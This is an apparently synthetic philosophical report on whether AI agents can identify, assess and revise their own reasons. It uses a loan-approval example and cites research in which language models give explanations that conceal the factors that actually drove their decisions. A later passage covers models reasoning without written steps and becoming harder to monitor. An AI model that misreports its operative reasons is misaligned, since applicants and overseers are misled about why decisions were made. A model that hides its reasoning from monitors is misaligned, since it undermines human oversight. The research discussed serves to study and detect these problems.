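# Whether artificial agents can reflect on their own reasons, and how to test for it

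## What it means to reflect on a reason

Reflection on reasons is the ability to identify what led one to a belief or action, judge whether it was a good reason, and keep or change the belief or action because of that judgment. For example, a manager might notice that she rejected a job candidate because he reminded her of a former colleague, decide that this is not a good reason to reject anyone, and reconsider his application. Philosophers have mostly studied this ability in humans. Researchers have begun to ask whether machines can have it too, because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now assess a loan application or a CV and write a fluent explanation of the assessment.

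### Good, operative and stated reasons

Suppose a bank uses an artificial agent to assess loan applications. An applicant with a modest income asks for £15,000, and the agent rejects her. When she asks why, it writes that her income is too low for the sum. The bank's auditor then resubmits the form, changing only the postcode to one from the other side of town, and the agent approves the loan. When the auditor restores the old postcode and raises the income by half, the agent rejects the application again. So the decision depended on her postcode rather than on the income the agent cited.

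The word "reason" can mean three things in this story. A *good reason* is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of a belief or an action (philosophers say "normative reason"). A low income is a good reason to refuse a large loan, since it makes repayment less likely. We assume the postcode is not a good reason, because it has no bearing on whether this applicant will repay. The *operative reason* is the consideration that produced the choice, here the postcode. The *stated reason* is the consideration the agent names when asked why it made the choice, here the income. The rejection may have been the right decision, but the agent made it for a bad reason and gave the applicant a false account of it.

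People's operative reasons can also differ from the good reasons for what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a good reason for it, but a corrupt minister may act only because it helps her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Singh's *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* describes two ways in which the reason someone acts on can fail to be good. A hiker who fights a mountain lion because it is dangerous is right about the danger, but the danger does not favour fighting. A woman who takes allergy medicine for a reaction she is not having acts on a false belief that would favour taking the medicine if it were true. The postcode case is like the hiker's. If the agent had misread an income of £31,000 as £13,000,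 its mistake would have been like the woman's.

Here, "operative reason" means whatever consideration produced the choice, whether or not the agent treated it as a reason. The term comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who uses it for what most other philosophers call a motivating reason, the reason for which someone acts. Many of them require more of a motivating reason than that it caused the choice. On Singh's account, a consideration is someone's reason only if she represents it as counting in favour of what she does, and this representation explains, in the right way, her doing it. By that standard, the postcode might be only a cause of the rejection and not the agent's reason for it.

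Something close to the bank's problem happens in real models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers and compared their decisions on pairs of synthetic applications that differed in one attribute. In one pair, adding a sentence about religious affiliation changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as an insurmountable concern when rejecting the application and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when approving it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision had changed.

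That average effect is small. The invented postcode decides its case by itself, but an attribute in a real model changes only a few decisions, so an operative reason will often be one of several. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair. Their method finds unmentioned operative reasons, and someone else has to judge whether those reasons are good.

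### Identifying, assessing and revising

Leonard Dung suggests in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that acting for reasons in a full sense may require a system to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them on that basis. For testing, it helps to separate this into three abilities: identifying the reason behind a judgement, assessing that reason, and revising the judgement because of the assessment. The loan agent could have any one of these without the others.

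Suppose the agent answers the applicant truthfully. It writes that the postcode tipped the decision, the auditor's test agrees, and there the matter rests. The agent has identified its reason and passed no verdict on it, much as an accurate log would. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), which builds on the layered picture of the mind by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, draws a line at this point. Recovering how a reasoner chose does not settle whether the choice was good, and it requires no system of values. It does require a record of the right kind, since a system that stores only its conclusions can report what it concluded but cannot report how it got there. (The paper keeps the word "reflection" for this recovery alone, a narrower use than the one here.)

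An agent can also assess a reason without identifying the reason it acted on. Asked whether a lender should hold a postcode against an applicant, it may argue well that the lender should not, without connecting the question to anything it has done. A harder case to spot is an agent that reviews its own rejection of an applicant, mistakes income for its reason, correctly judges income to be a fair ground, and upholds the decision. The review looks conscientious and each evaluative step is sound, but income played no part in the rejection.

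Revision is the easiest part of reflection to produce on its own. For example, an agent that rejected a loan because of the applicant's postcode might approve it when the applicant writes "Are you sure?", without judging whether the postcode was a good reason. An agent may also name the postcode as its reason and condemn the use of postcodes, but fail to revise its behavior and reject the next applicant from the same street.

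Reflection does not always end in a change of mind. Suppose an agent correctly finds that it rejected an applicant because of income, judges that reason good and lets the rejection stand. It has reflected as fully as an agent that reverses its decision, provided that a different verdict on the reason would have led to a different decision. A single reversal, or a single refusal to reverse, is therefore weak evidence of reflection. An observer needs to see what the agent does both when its reason is bad and when it is good.

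### States about the world and states about oneself

People usually weigh reasons without looking inward. Shakespeare's Othello, deciding to kill his wife Desdemona because he believes her unfaithful, thinks about what she has or has not done. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he does not consider whether he believes this or that. The mental states that guide him are first-order, meaning that they are about the world. He would need a second-order state, one about another of his own mental states, to ask whether he believes in the affair only because Iago has manipulated him.

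In the loan agent, an internal state that carries the applicant's postcode is first-order. A second-order representation would be about the agent's own processing, such as the postcode's influence on its decision. The grammar of a sentence doesn't reliably show which kind of representation produced it. "I rejected this application because of the income" reads like a self-report, but a system could produce it from the application form alone, by picking the most common reason for refusing a loan. A system performs *reactive computation* if it goes from inputs and internal states to outputs without representing or assessing those states as its own, however elaborate the processing.

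*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) sets out the conditions that many philosophers have come to agree an internal state must meet to be *about* something. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information to guide what it does next. The state must also be able to get the thing wrong, which requires a standard for what it is supposed to track, usually supplied by evolution or learning. Millière and Buckner give the example of grammatical number. Researchers check whether they can read "singular" or "plural" off a model's internal values when it processes the subject of a sentence, then alter those values and see whether the verb changes to match.

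The same conditions apply to states that represent other states. A state inside the loan agent would represent the postcode's influence on the decision if it varied with the strength of that influence, if the agent's explanation or reconsideration of the decision depended on it, and if it could mistakenly register an influence that was absent. Encoding the postcode would not be enough, because the postcode is information on the form, not its influence on the decision.

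### What "agent" means for a language model

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt how they act. An agentic language model is a model plus a *harness*, ordinary code that controls how the model runs. In the bank, the harness gives the model the application form, and the model writes a request for the applicant's credit record. The harness fetches the record, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a decision, which the harness files.

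This engineering sense of "agent" leaves most questions about reasons open. Dung describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and acting for reasons. A bare language model scores low on autonomy and efficacy, since it does nothing until prompted and then only produces text. A harness that files decisions by itself adds efficacy but no capacity to reflect. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not agents in the sense that matters for moral responsibility, because reasons do not guide their outputs and the models do not own those outputs as commitments. The bank's system can be an agent in the textbook's sense whether or not Keshet is right.

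The harness complicates the question of what is supposed to reflect. It could rerun each rejected application with a different postcode and give the model the result. The combined system could then identify its operative reason, but it would do so as an auditor does, by experimenting from outside. This method would not involve *privileged access*, a way of learning about one's own states that is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same resources.

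### An answer, then an explanation

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple arithmetic operations whose settings, called weights, are learned from data rather than written by a programmer. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. The network has a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for each token using information from other tokens in the text. Researchers examine these numbers, called *activations*, when they look for a model's internal states.

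Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across trillions of words. They then use *fine-tuning*, further training on selected examples and human rankings of responses, to make the model answer questions rather than just continue text. The most advanced models also learn to write a *reasoning trace*, in which they work through a problem before answering. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that training rewarded it for predicting them. Likewise, the training objective alone cannot show that a model is unable to reflect.

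When the loan agent explains a rejection it has already issued, it runs the network again on a longer text. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes the two steps as two functions:

$$Y = f(X, U_Y), \qquad Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt (the loan form), $Y$ is the decision, $Z$ is the explanation, and the $U$ terms are hidden influences such as tendencies from training and randomness in the choice of tokens. The same weights compute both $f$ and $g$, but $g$ receives the decision only as a finished output. The postcode is available to $g$ because it is on the form, but nothing makes its role in $g$ depend on its role in $f$.

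*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) concludes that genuine introspection is unlikely because a model generates its explanations by the same process as its predictions, without access to information about that process. This overstates the case, since the network can draw on activations it computed over the form and the decision while it writes the explanation. These activations provide a path from the original computation to the explanation, but whether the model uses that path is an open question.

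A model's explanation of how it reached an answer sometimes doesn't match the process that produced it. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers followed the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. But the model explained that it had carried the one, as schoolchildren do. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to do addition separately.

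Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tried to test directly whether small models' explanations use a cue that influenced their answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence reporting that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8 per cent of explanations attributed the answer to the expert, and in the fourth 6.4 per cent did. The text alone cannot show whether the other explanations ignored the cue or drew on it without mentioning it. Interventions on the models' activations did not settle the matter. When Eftekharizadeh repeated the procedure with the cue labels scrambled, it reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the strongest effect. One further model passed one of the tests, but the comparison was flawed. The paper's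 verdict on whether explanations use the cue is "not established".

Models' explanations of their own answers can still help predict their behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave models' self-explanations to other models, which then had to predict how the first models would behave. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can contain useful information about a model's criteria without drawing on the computation that produced the particular answer, just as a colleague who has watched a loan officer for years can often explain her decisions well without knowing what she was thinking.

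A reasoning trace is more likely than an after-the-fact explanation to match how the model reached its answer, because the model writes the trace first and the answer can depend on it. But a match is not guaranteed. Anthropic found that Claude's written steps for the square root of 0.64 agreed with its internal computation. For the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of it inside the model. The Claude Sonnet 4 loan decisions also came with written reasoning, most of which did not mention religion.

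Suppose a bank's agent rejects a loan application, then writes that the postcode decided the case, that postcodes are no ground for refusing credit, and that it withdraws the rejection. An agent that had reflected on its reason would write this, but so might a model trained on many human apologies. *Introspection* means forming judgements about one's own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* starts from the problem that conversation alone cannot distinguish introspection from *confabulation*, a sincere but invented account of one's own reasons. We therefore need to ask whether a machine can identify the reason it acted on, assess it, and act on that assessment, and what evidence beyond the machine's own account would show that it had.

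## Reflection, conscious experience and the flow of thought

A loan officer takes the bus home after a day of deciding applications. She feels the cold window against her arm. Her thoughts drift from the last applicant, whom she refused, to the street he lives on, and then to a cousin who lived there and never repaid a debt. She realises that the cousin was on her mind when she refused the loan, decides that this is no reason to turn down a stranger, and resolves to reopen the file in the morning.

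There is something it is like for her to feel the cold glass. Philosophers call this *phenomenal consciousness*, or experience. Her thoughts also follow one another, each prompting the next, and this flow would have continued whether or not she examined any of it. She also takes a stand on one of her thoughts when she judges that her cousin's debts should not count against the applicant, and she acts on that judgment. Reflection on reasons requires taking a stand. Whether it also requires experience matters for machines, because a language model can produce a long flow of text and nobody knows whether it experiences anything.

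The word "consciousness" covers all of this. The philosopher Ned Block, in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness* (1995), calls it a "mongrel concept" and separates phenomenal consciousness from *access consciousness*. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. In an interview with Neil Manson, Block adds reflective consciousness and self-consciousness to the list, and argues that science should distinguish all four. A state can be available for reasoning without being an object of reflection. The officer's memory of her cousin, for example, was available to her for several stops before she asked whether it was a good reason for anything.

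### Watching one's mind and making it up

In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher B. Scot Rousse argues that research on machine consciousness concentrates on experience and neglects people's ability to make up their own minds. In a talk based on the paper, *AI, Consciousness, and Moral Disorientation*, he distinguishes both experience and this ability from observing one's own mind.

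*Pre-reflective experience* is simply being aware of things. It comes as a stream, and the subject has it as their own without observing or judging it. The officer had it when she felt the cold window. Rousse treats the flow as a feature of experience, which fits people well enough. For machines it is safer to treat flow and experience separately, since a program can run through a series of steps whether or not it experiences anything.

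A person watches her own mind when she notices what is going on in it. Rousse compares her to a projectionist in a theatre, who has a privileged view of the show but is still only a spectator. The officer was watching her mind when she noticed that she had been thinking about the cousin, and she made up her mind when she decided that the cousin should not count. Implicit bias shows that what a person learns about his own mind can differ from what he has decided. Someone may discover from his own behavior that he is biased against a group, sincerely reject the bias, and still have it. He knows about the bias much as an observant colleague might, and he would not defend it as his view.

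Rousse traces the idea of making up one's mind to Kant, who wrote in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that "it must be possible for the 'I think' to accompany all my representations". Rousse reads the "I think" as a standpoint from which someone can bring different experiences together and judge what they show, rather than as constant monitoring of one's thoughts. For example, a hungry office worker sees a dark sky and hurrying pedestrians, smells rain, and watches the food truck close its window. These impressions could pass through her mind one after another without leading to a judgment. To judge that the truck is closed, she has to take them as evidence for a claim about the world, and be ready to withdraw that claim if the window opens again.

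Combining evidence is not enough for reflection. A credit-scoring formula combines income, debts and postcode into a single number, but nobody thinks the formula reflects. Rousse's account must also require that the subject can ask whether one thing is good evidence for another, which Rousse spells out in a list of conditions for being answerable for a belief.

Kant also contrasted the mind's capacity to be affected by things with its capacity to start activity from itself, which he called spontaneity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kant* describes spontaneity as needing no external trigger. A language model does nothing until it receives a prompt. This does not rule out real reflection, though it might seem to prevent the model from ever making up its mind in Kant's sense, because people also often reflect only when someone else prompts them. Rousse points out that we usually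 step back from our habits when something goes wrong or another person challenges us. For example, a loan officer might start to reflect because a colleague asks, "Why did you refuse him?"

### Learning what one believes by looking at the world

If someone asked whether you think there will be a third world war, you would probably consider armies, alliances and treaties, just as you would if they asked whether there *will* be one. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this observation, and Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, quotes it before arguing against the theories that grew out of it.

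The best known of these theories, and the one Rousse relies on, is Richard Moran's. Moran (2004) explains in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* that the question "Do I believe that P?" is *transparent* to the question "Is P true?" when a person answers the first in the same way as the second, without consulting evidence about herself. This would explain why people can usually say what they believe without observing their own behavior, and why others generally take their word for it. On this view, a person who says what she believes is deciding what to think, rather than reporting on a hidden object that she sees better than anyone else.

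Moran distinguishes two kinds of question that a person can ask about her own mind. She answers a *theoretical* question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering an existing state, and a *deliberative* question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making up her mind. The difference is clearest when the two conflict. Moran uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler with weak resolve. If he wonders whether he will gamble tonight, he can look at his record and predict that he will, or he can decide that he won't. A friend could predict his behavior just as well but couldn't make the decision for him.

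The philosopher Jane Heal objects that this picture gives people too much control over their beliefs, since many of those beliefs are formed by things they don't control. In his *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), Moran agrees that people do not reach most of their beliefs by deliberating. Someone who sees a kettle on her kitchen counter, for example, cannot help believing that it is there. But he claims that people can sometimes settle what they believe by assessing the reasons for it, and that their beliefs normally remain sensitive to their other evidence. If an experimenter told the same person that she was about to see things that were not there, she might stop trusting her eyes.

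Moran also treats transparency as an achievement that can fail, not as a rule of logic. It gives a person knowledge of what she believes only if the reasons she considers determine her belief. When they do not, she has to learn about herself as an outsider would. Someone with a phobia of spiders may conclude, on excellent evidence, that the spider in the bath is harmless and still be unable to go near it. Weighing that evidence will not tell her that she is afraid.

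*Self-Knowledge and Transparency* points out that Evans does not explicitly say what someone does after examining the evidence and concluding that there will be a war. The simplest possibility is that she turns this conclusion about the world into one about herself by putting "I believe that" in front of it. A language model could do this without any second-order representation. It could conclude that there will be a war and write "I believe there will be a war" because that is how people phrase such answers. A model that correctly states its beliefs may therefore be representing only the world.

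Transparency is even less help with finding an operative reason. The manager in the earlier example rejected a candidate because he resembled a former colleague. If she asks herself whether he is right for the job, she will look at his experience and references, as Moran recommends, and may find that his experience is thin. This could be a good reason to reject him, but it does not tell her what led her to do so. The resemblance may even be making his experience look thinner to her than it is. She could reconsider the decision repeatedly without discovering the resemblance's influence. To discover it, she has to ask a theoretical question about herself, and then a deliberative one about whether a resemblance should count.

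Reflecting on reasons combines two activities that Rousse and Moran distinguish: discovering one's operative reason, and making up one's mind by assessing that reason and revising the judgment. Philosophers disagree about which is more basic to self-knowledge. Agentialists, including Moran, say that the rival empiricist view turns people into "mere observers of a passing cognitive show", and *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (2018) defends empiricism against this charge. This report does not need to settle the dispute, because reflection requires both activities. A manager who rejected a candidate out of bias might never find the bias by deliberating alone, and noticing it would not change the outcome unless she also reconsidered her decision.

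### A daydreamer, a cat and a machine without experience

Images and trains of association can pass through a person's mind without committing the person to anything, a point Rousse takes from the logician Gottlob Frege. For example, a man in a dull meeting might imagine that he has resigned and is sailing around the world. In the daydream, a storm comes up, he lowers the sails, and he thinks about what he would say to his old boss. He is having experiences and his thoughts flow coherently, but he does not believe that he is at sea and has not decided to resign.

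The daydreamer can still reflect. If a colleague asked whether he was really thinking of resigning, he could consider the question and answer. Rousse stresses that people have this capacity even when they are not using it, so one failure to reflect is weak evidence that an agent cannot do so. Rousse also suggests that the capacity can weaken while the flow of thought continues, as when a drug loosens someone's grip on what he believes. Rousse makes this suggestion in reply to a cognitive scientist's joke about philosophers and drugs, and cites no studies of it.

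Rousse gives the example of a cat that has learned to expect food when it hears a tin opener. There is something it is like to be the cat as it waits, and its expectation is connected in the right way to the sound. But the cat does not judge that the sound is a sign of food, and it cannot ask whether the inference is a good one. Rousse adds that it cannot revise its expectation in light of counter-evidence, which is too strong if it means that the expectation cannot change. If its owner opens only tins of beans, the cat will probably stop running to the kitchen. Repeated disappointment would weaken its expectation without the cat having to consider whether the sound was a good reason to expect food. An engineer could change the bank's loan agent in much the same way, by training it until postcodes no longer affected its decisions.

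The cat example shows that experience and useful learning can occur without reflection, at least in principle. Rousse presents no experiments on cats, and real cats may be capable of more than the one in the example.

It is harder to say whether reflection can occur without experience. Imagine a machine that correctly finds that a postcode tipped its decision to refuse a loan, judges that this is a bad reason, and approves the loan because of that judgment, all without any conscious experience. Rousse reports that the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton have both speculated that roughly this kind of system is possible. The description does not seem to contradict itself, but this shows only that "reflection" and "experience" have different meanings. People could describe water before they knew it contained hydrogen, and reflection may similarly turn out to involve experience.

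### The argument that reflection requires consciousness

Rousse thinks that today's language models are highly unlikely to have unified experience of the human kind. If this is true and reflection requires such experience, then models cannot reflect, and there is no need to run any tests. One argument for the requirement draws on *higher-order theories* of consciousness, according to which a mental state is conscious when the subject has a suitable representation of being in that state. It goes like this:

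1. To reflect on a reason, an agent must represent one of its own states, namely the one that moved it.
2. When an agent represents one of its own states in a suitable way, that state is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be in it.
3. The representation involved in reflection is of the suitable kind.
4. So any agent that reflects has conscious experience, and a system without experience cannot reflect.

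Many philosophers and neuroscientists reject the central claim of higher-order theories, that a representation makes a state conscious. Even someone who accepts it has reason to doubt that reflection always involves the right kind of representation. Higher-order theories commonly require a person's awareness of her state to seem direct to her, rather than inferred from evidence. Suppose an auditor shows the loan officer her figures for the year, and she concludes that applicants' postcodes have been swaying her. She now represents an influence on her own decisions, and can assess and correct for it. But inferring the influence from the figures does not make it something she felt when she made the decisions.

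The argument also does little to rule machines out. On a higher-order theory, consciousness results from the right kind of self-representation, so an agent does not need to be conscious before it can represent itself. If researchers found that a model represented its own states in the right way, a higher-order theorist should conclude that the model was conscious. To dismiss the finding on the ground that models are not conscious, the theorist would need separate evidence that they aren't.

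Rousse's own view suggests a different argument. In people, experience comes before reflection and supplies its material. We can turn our attention to a feeling or a thought because it is already present to us as ours. If only experience can make a state present in this way, then a system without experience has nothing of its own to reflect on. The argument is weakest where it generalizes from people to all other systems. People also do long division consciously, yet nearly everyone believes that a pocket calculator divides without any experience. To show that reflection is different from division, the argument would have to identify something experience does in reflection that nothing else could do.

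Conscious experience might contribute to reflection by making an agent care whether it is wrong. Rousse, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher John Haugeland, says that a system without experience could not "give a damn" about being wrong. An agent that revises a belief only because it received a correction is merely responding to an input. One might think that to revise the belief *because the belief was mistaken*, the agent has to care about the mistake, and perhaps an agent that feels nothing can't care about anything.

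The functional reply to all of these arguments begins with what an agent does when it reflects. It identifies its reason, assesses it and acts on the verdict, and this description does not include experience. The agent must be aware of its reason in Block's access sense, meaning that the information is available for reasoning, but phenomenal consciousness would be a further fact about the agent. A mistake can also matter to the agent without any felt dismay, in the sense that discovering it reliably changes what the agent does, even when the change has drawbacks or the user would rather hear something else. Rousse comes close to granting this by allowing that a system without experience might act with dependable moral competence.

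The functional reply concerns only reflection. People sometimes confuse it with *computational functionalism*, the view that running the right computation is enough to produce conscious experience. Rousse calls that view dubious. Someone who believes only living things can have experiences may still accept that a machine could find a bad reason behind its decision and correct it.

The reply does depend on defining reflection by its role, and a critic may answer that reflection without caring shouldn't be called reflection. That objection raises a real issue about how we should treat such a machine. Rousse observes that it might be a moral agent, answerable for what it does, without being a moral patient, something that others can wrong. Our moral categories don't cover that combination. Still, an applicant who wants to know whether the bank's system can detect its own use of her postcode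 doesn't first need to know whether it has feelings.

### A reasoning trace as a flow of thought

A language model's reasoning trace looks more like a flow of thought than anything else it produces. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how quickly opinion about these traces has changed. Researchers at Apple called the reasoning in them an illusion, because models' accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Then reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. These results are strong evidence that models that write traces can solve very difficult problems, but a model can solve a problem without assessing its own reasons.

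Suppose the bank's agent writes three pages before it refuses a loan. It starts from the premise that people in the applicant's postcode do not repay. It calculates how much the bank would lose, compares this with the interest the loan would earn, corrects an arithmetic error, and concludes that the bank should refuse. Each step follows from the one before, but the agent never checks where the premise came from, whether it is true, or whether it should count against this applicant. It has therefore not reflected on the reason that decided the case, and ten more pages of the same kind would not change that. Models also write phrases such as "wait, let me check", which look more like reflection, but it takes further evidence to show that these phrases affect the answer.

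A model can still reflect in its trace. If the agent wrote early in the trace that it was leaning towards refusal because of the postcode, and then that this was a bad reason, those sentences could change its final decision. For this to be reflection, the agent would have to be right about why it was leaning that way, and traces sometimes leave out a cause. Its judgement that the postcode was a bad reason would also have to be what changed the decision.

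A trace also doesn't contain all of a model's thinking. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that a model writes out from reasoning within its internal representations. Models can now solve difficult problems using only the second kind. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports tests in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models that the institute had tested earlier managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the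 models took.

Models' ability to reason without written steps is likely to keep growing as they improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models are better at this when their original training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect.

If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything down, it might also assess a reason without writing anything down. The bank's agent may therefore have questioned the postcode even if its trace contains no sign of this. But computation is not reflective just because it is hidden. A model that silently solves an equation may have no representation of why it chose one method over another. To show that the agent had silently reflected on the postcode, researchers would need to find a second-order representation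 of the postcode's influence and activations that carried a verdict on that influence, and then show that altering the verdict altered the agent's decision.

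## Whether responding to reasons requires reflecting on them

A woman leaving for work sees dark clouds and takes an umbrella. The clouds are a good reason to take it, because they make rain likely, and they are also her operative reason. But she is thinking about a meeting and never thinks of the clouds as a reason. Some philosophers hold that she responds to a reason only if she could at least have recognised it as one. Others think it is enough that she has learned to respond sensibly to clouds.

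Whether responding to reasons requires the ability to reflect on them affects what we can learn from a machine's behavior. Suppose a bank's agent refuses large loans to people with low incomes, approves them when incomes are higher, and ignores postcodes. It seems to be responding to a good reason. If responding to a reason always requires the ability to reflect on it, then an agent that really responds to income can also reflect on its use of income. If not, the agent may handle income well without being able to reflect on anything.

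### The ability to step back

The philosopher John McDowell is the best known defender of the first view. *Agent and Person*, a thesis chapter on his work, illustrates the view with a dog that runs from danger. The danger is a reason to run, and the dog responds to it, but not *as* a reason. A person who feels the same urge can step back and ask whether the danger is a sufficient reason to run here and now. For example, a walker who hears a dog growl may want to run, notice that the dog is behind a high fence, and keep walking. McDowell reserves the word "rationality" for this "responsiveness to reasons as such", and thinks the ability to step back arrives with language.

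People don't step back before everything they do, and McDowell doesn't require them to. "It is enough that one could," he writes. So the woman with the umbrella qualifies if she could have considered whether the clouds justified carrying it, even though she didn't.

This helps McDowell answer an objection from Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that experts stop following rules in a detached way and become absorbed in the situation. A good driver, for example, brakes before she has time to think. McDowell can accept this, since he requires only that she be able to ask whether braking was called for. According to *Agent and Person*, Dreyfus later admitted that he had misunderstood McDowell's conception of rationality.

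In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard (2009) explains why people need reasons. On her account, an animal perceives a world already sorted into things to eat, to avoid, to mate with or to care for, and these perceptions cause what it does. She calls such a representation the *ground* of the action it causes. People have such perceptions too, but are also aware of being inclined to act on them. This awareness opens a "reflective distance" between the ground and the action. A person who notices that the clouds incline her to take an umbrella has to decide whether to act on that inclination. If she endorses the clouds as a ground for taking the umbrella, they become her reason.

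For Korsgaard, a reason is a ground that the person has endorsed. She rejects the view, which she attributes to Scanlon and others, that reasons exist independently of us and that we use reason to detect them. She thinks it would be remarkably lucky if creatures who needed reasons in order to decide anything found that they already existed. But a person can endorse a bad reason. An objective reason is one that she would arrive at by carrying her thinking through correctly, so a loan officer who endorses the use of postcodes can still be wrong about them.

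Korsgaard's account is convincing about someone who has noticed her own inclination, because she then has to decide whether to act on it. We learn less from it about a creature that never notices its inclinations. Korsgaard would say such a creature acts on grounds, not reasons. But she allows that its perceptions can guide it intelligently, and someone who thinks reasons exist independently of endorsement will say some of those grounds are good reasons. This dispute is partly about what to call a reason. McDowell's claim is easier to test against examples, because he allows that the dog has a reason and asks what more a rational animal can do with it.

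### Critical reasoners and wantons

The philosopher Tyler Burge also gives an important role to recognising reasons as reasons. He calls reasoning with this awareness *critical reasoning*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, it involves judging one's own thoughts and their status as reasons, and so requires knowing what those thoughts are. The woman cannot assess the clouds as her reason for taking the umbrella if she doesn't know that she took it because of them.

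Burge explains some of this self-knowledge with *self-verifying judgments*. If the woman thinks, "I am now thinking that it will rain," her thought makes itself true, because she cannot think it without thinking about rain. The encyclopedia's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* raises the concern that people learn too little about their reasons from these judgments. The woman would know that she was thinking about rain, but not whether that thought led her to take the umbrella or whether she took it because her husband always does.

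Burge allows that a creature can believe things for good reasons without being capable of critical reasoning. He is one of the main theorists of *entitlement*, a kind of support for a belief that the believer need not understand or be able to recognise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, one motive for the idea is that children and animals seem to know basic things about the world without reflecting on them. Burge still thinks that reflection makes a great difference to what sort of being one is. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding*, he treats it as one expression of the capacities that make selves and persons what they are. This is compatible with a toddler having good grounds to believe that the cat is on the sofa.

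Harry Frankfurt distinguishes persons from other creatures by a different kind of reflection, which concerns desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971), he considers a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that leads you to act. A *wanton* has desires but no second-order volitions, and does not care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt counts as wantons all nonhuman animals that have desires, very young children, and perhaps some adults.

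Frankfurt says that a wanton may have "rational faculties of a high order" and deliberate about how to get what he wants. He could check the sky and the forecast and conclude that the clouds are a good reason to take an umbrella, without ever asking whether he wants to be someone who fusses about getting wet. Since he can recognise some reasons as reasons, he is not a counterexample to McDowell. But he does show that an agent could be very good at assessing means without ever assessing the desires they serve. A loan agent might check carefully whether postcodes predict repayment and never question whether it should base the decision on the bank's profit.

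### Hofmann's argument from perception

Hofmann (2024), in *Rationality and Reflection*, argues that McDowell's requirement is too strong even for ordinary adults. By rationality, he means properly responding to good reasons. By reflection, he means a self-conscious state that represents whether one's own belief or intention is justified. This is less than reflection on reasons as defined earlier, because it doesn't include changing one's mind, so if responding to reasons doesn't require Hofmann's reflection, it doesn't require the fuller kind either. He breaks the view he opposes into three theses:

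- **U1:** Properly responding to good reasons requires self-conscious reflection to be present.
- **U2:** The reflection that rationality requires is reflection on one's own reasons.
- **U3:** Properly responding to good reasons therefore requires self-conscious reflection on one's own reasons.

If "present" means that reflection is actually taking place, the woman with the umbrella is a counterexample to U1, and so is almost everyone else on an ordinary morning. McDowell therefore requires only a potential for reflection, a step Hofmann calls the "modal move". Hofmann asks why an unused potential should matter. A bridge's safety depends on how much weight it could carry, but the result of a football match depends on the goals actually scored. He finds no argument in McDowell that responding to a reason depends on a potential, as a bridge's safety does.

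A defender of McDowell could point out that responding to a reason, like the safety of a bridge, depends partly on what would happen in other circumstances. If the woman would have grabbed the umbrella under a clear blue sky as well, she wasn't responding to the clouds. But this shows only that she needs some potential. A habit of taking an umbrella under dark clouds and leaving it at home under blue skies would also supply one, and it need not include any ability to think about her reasons.

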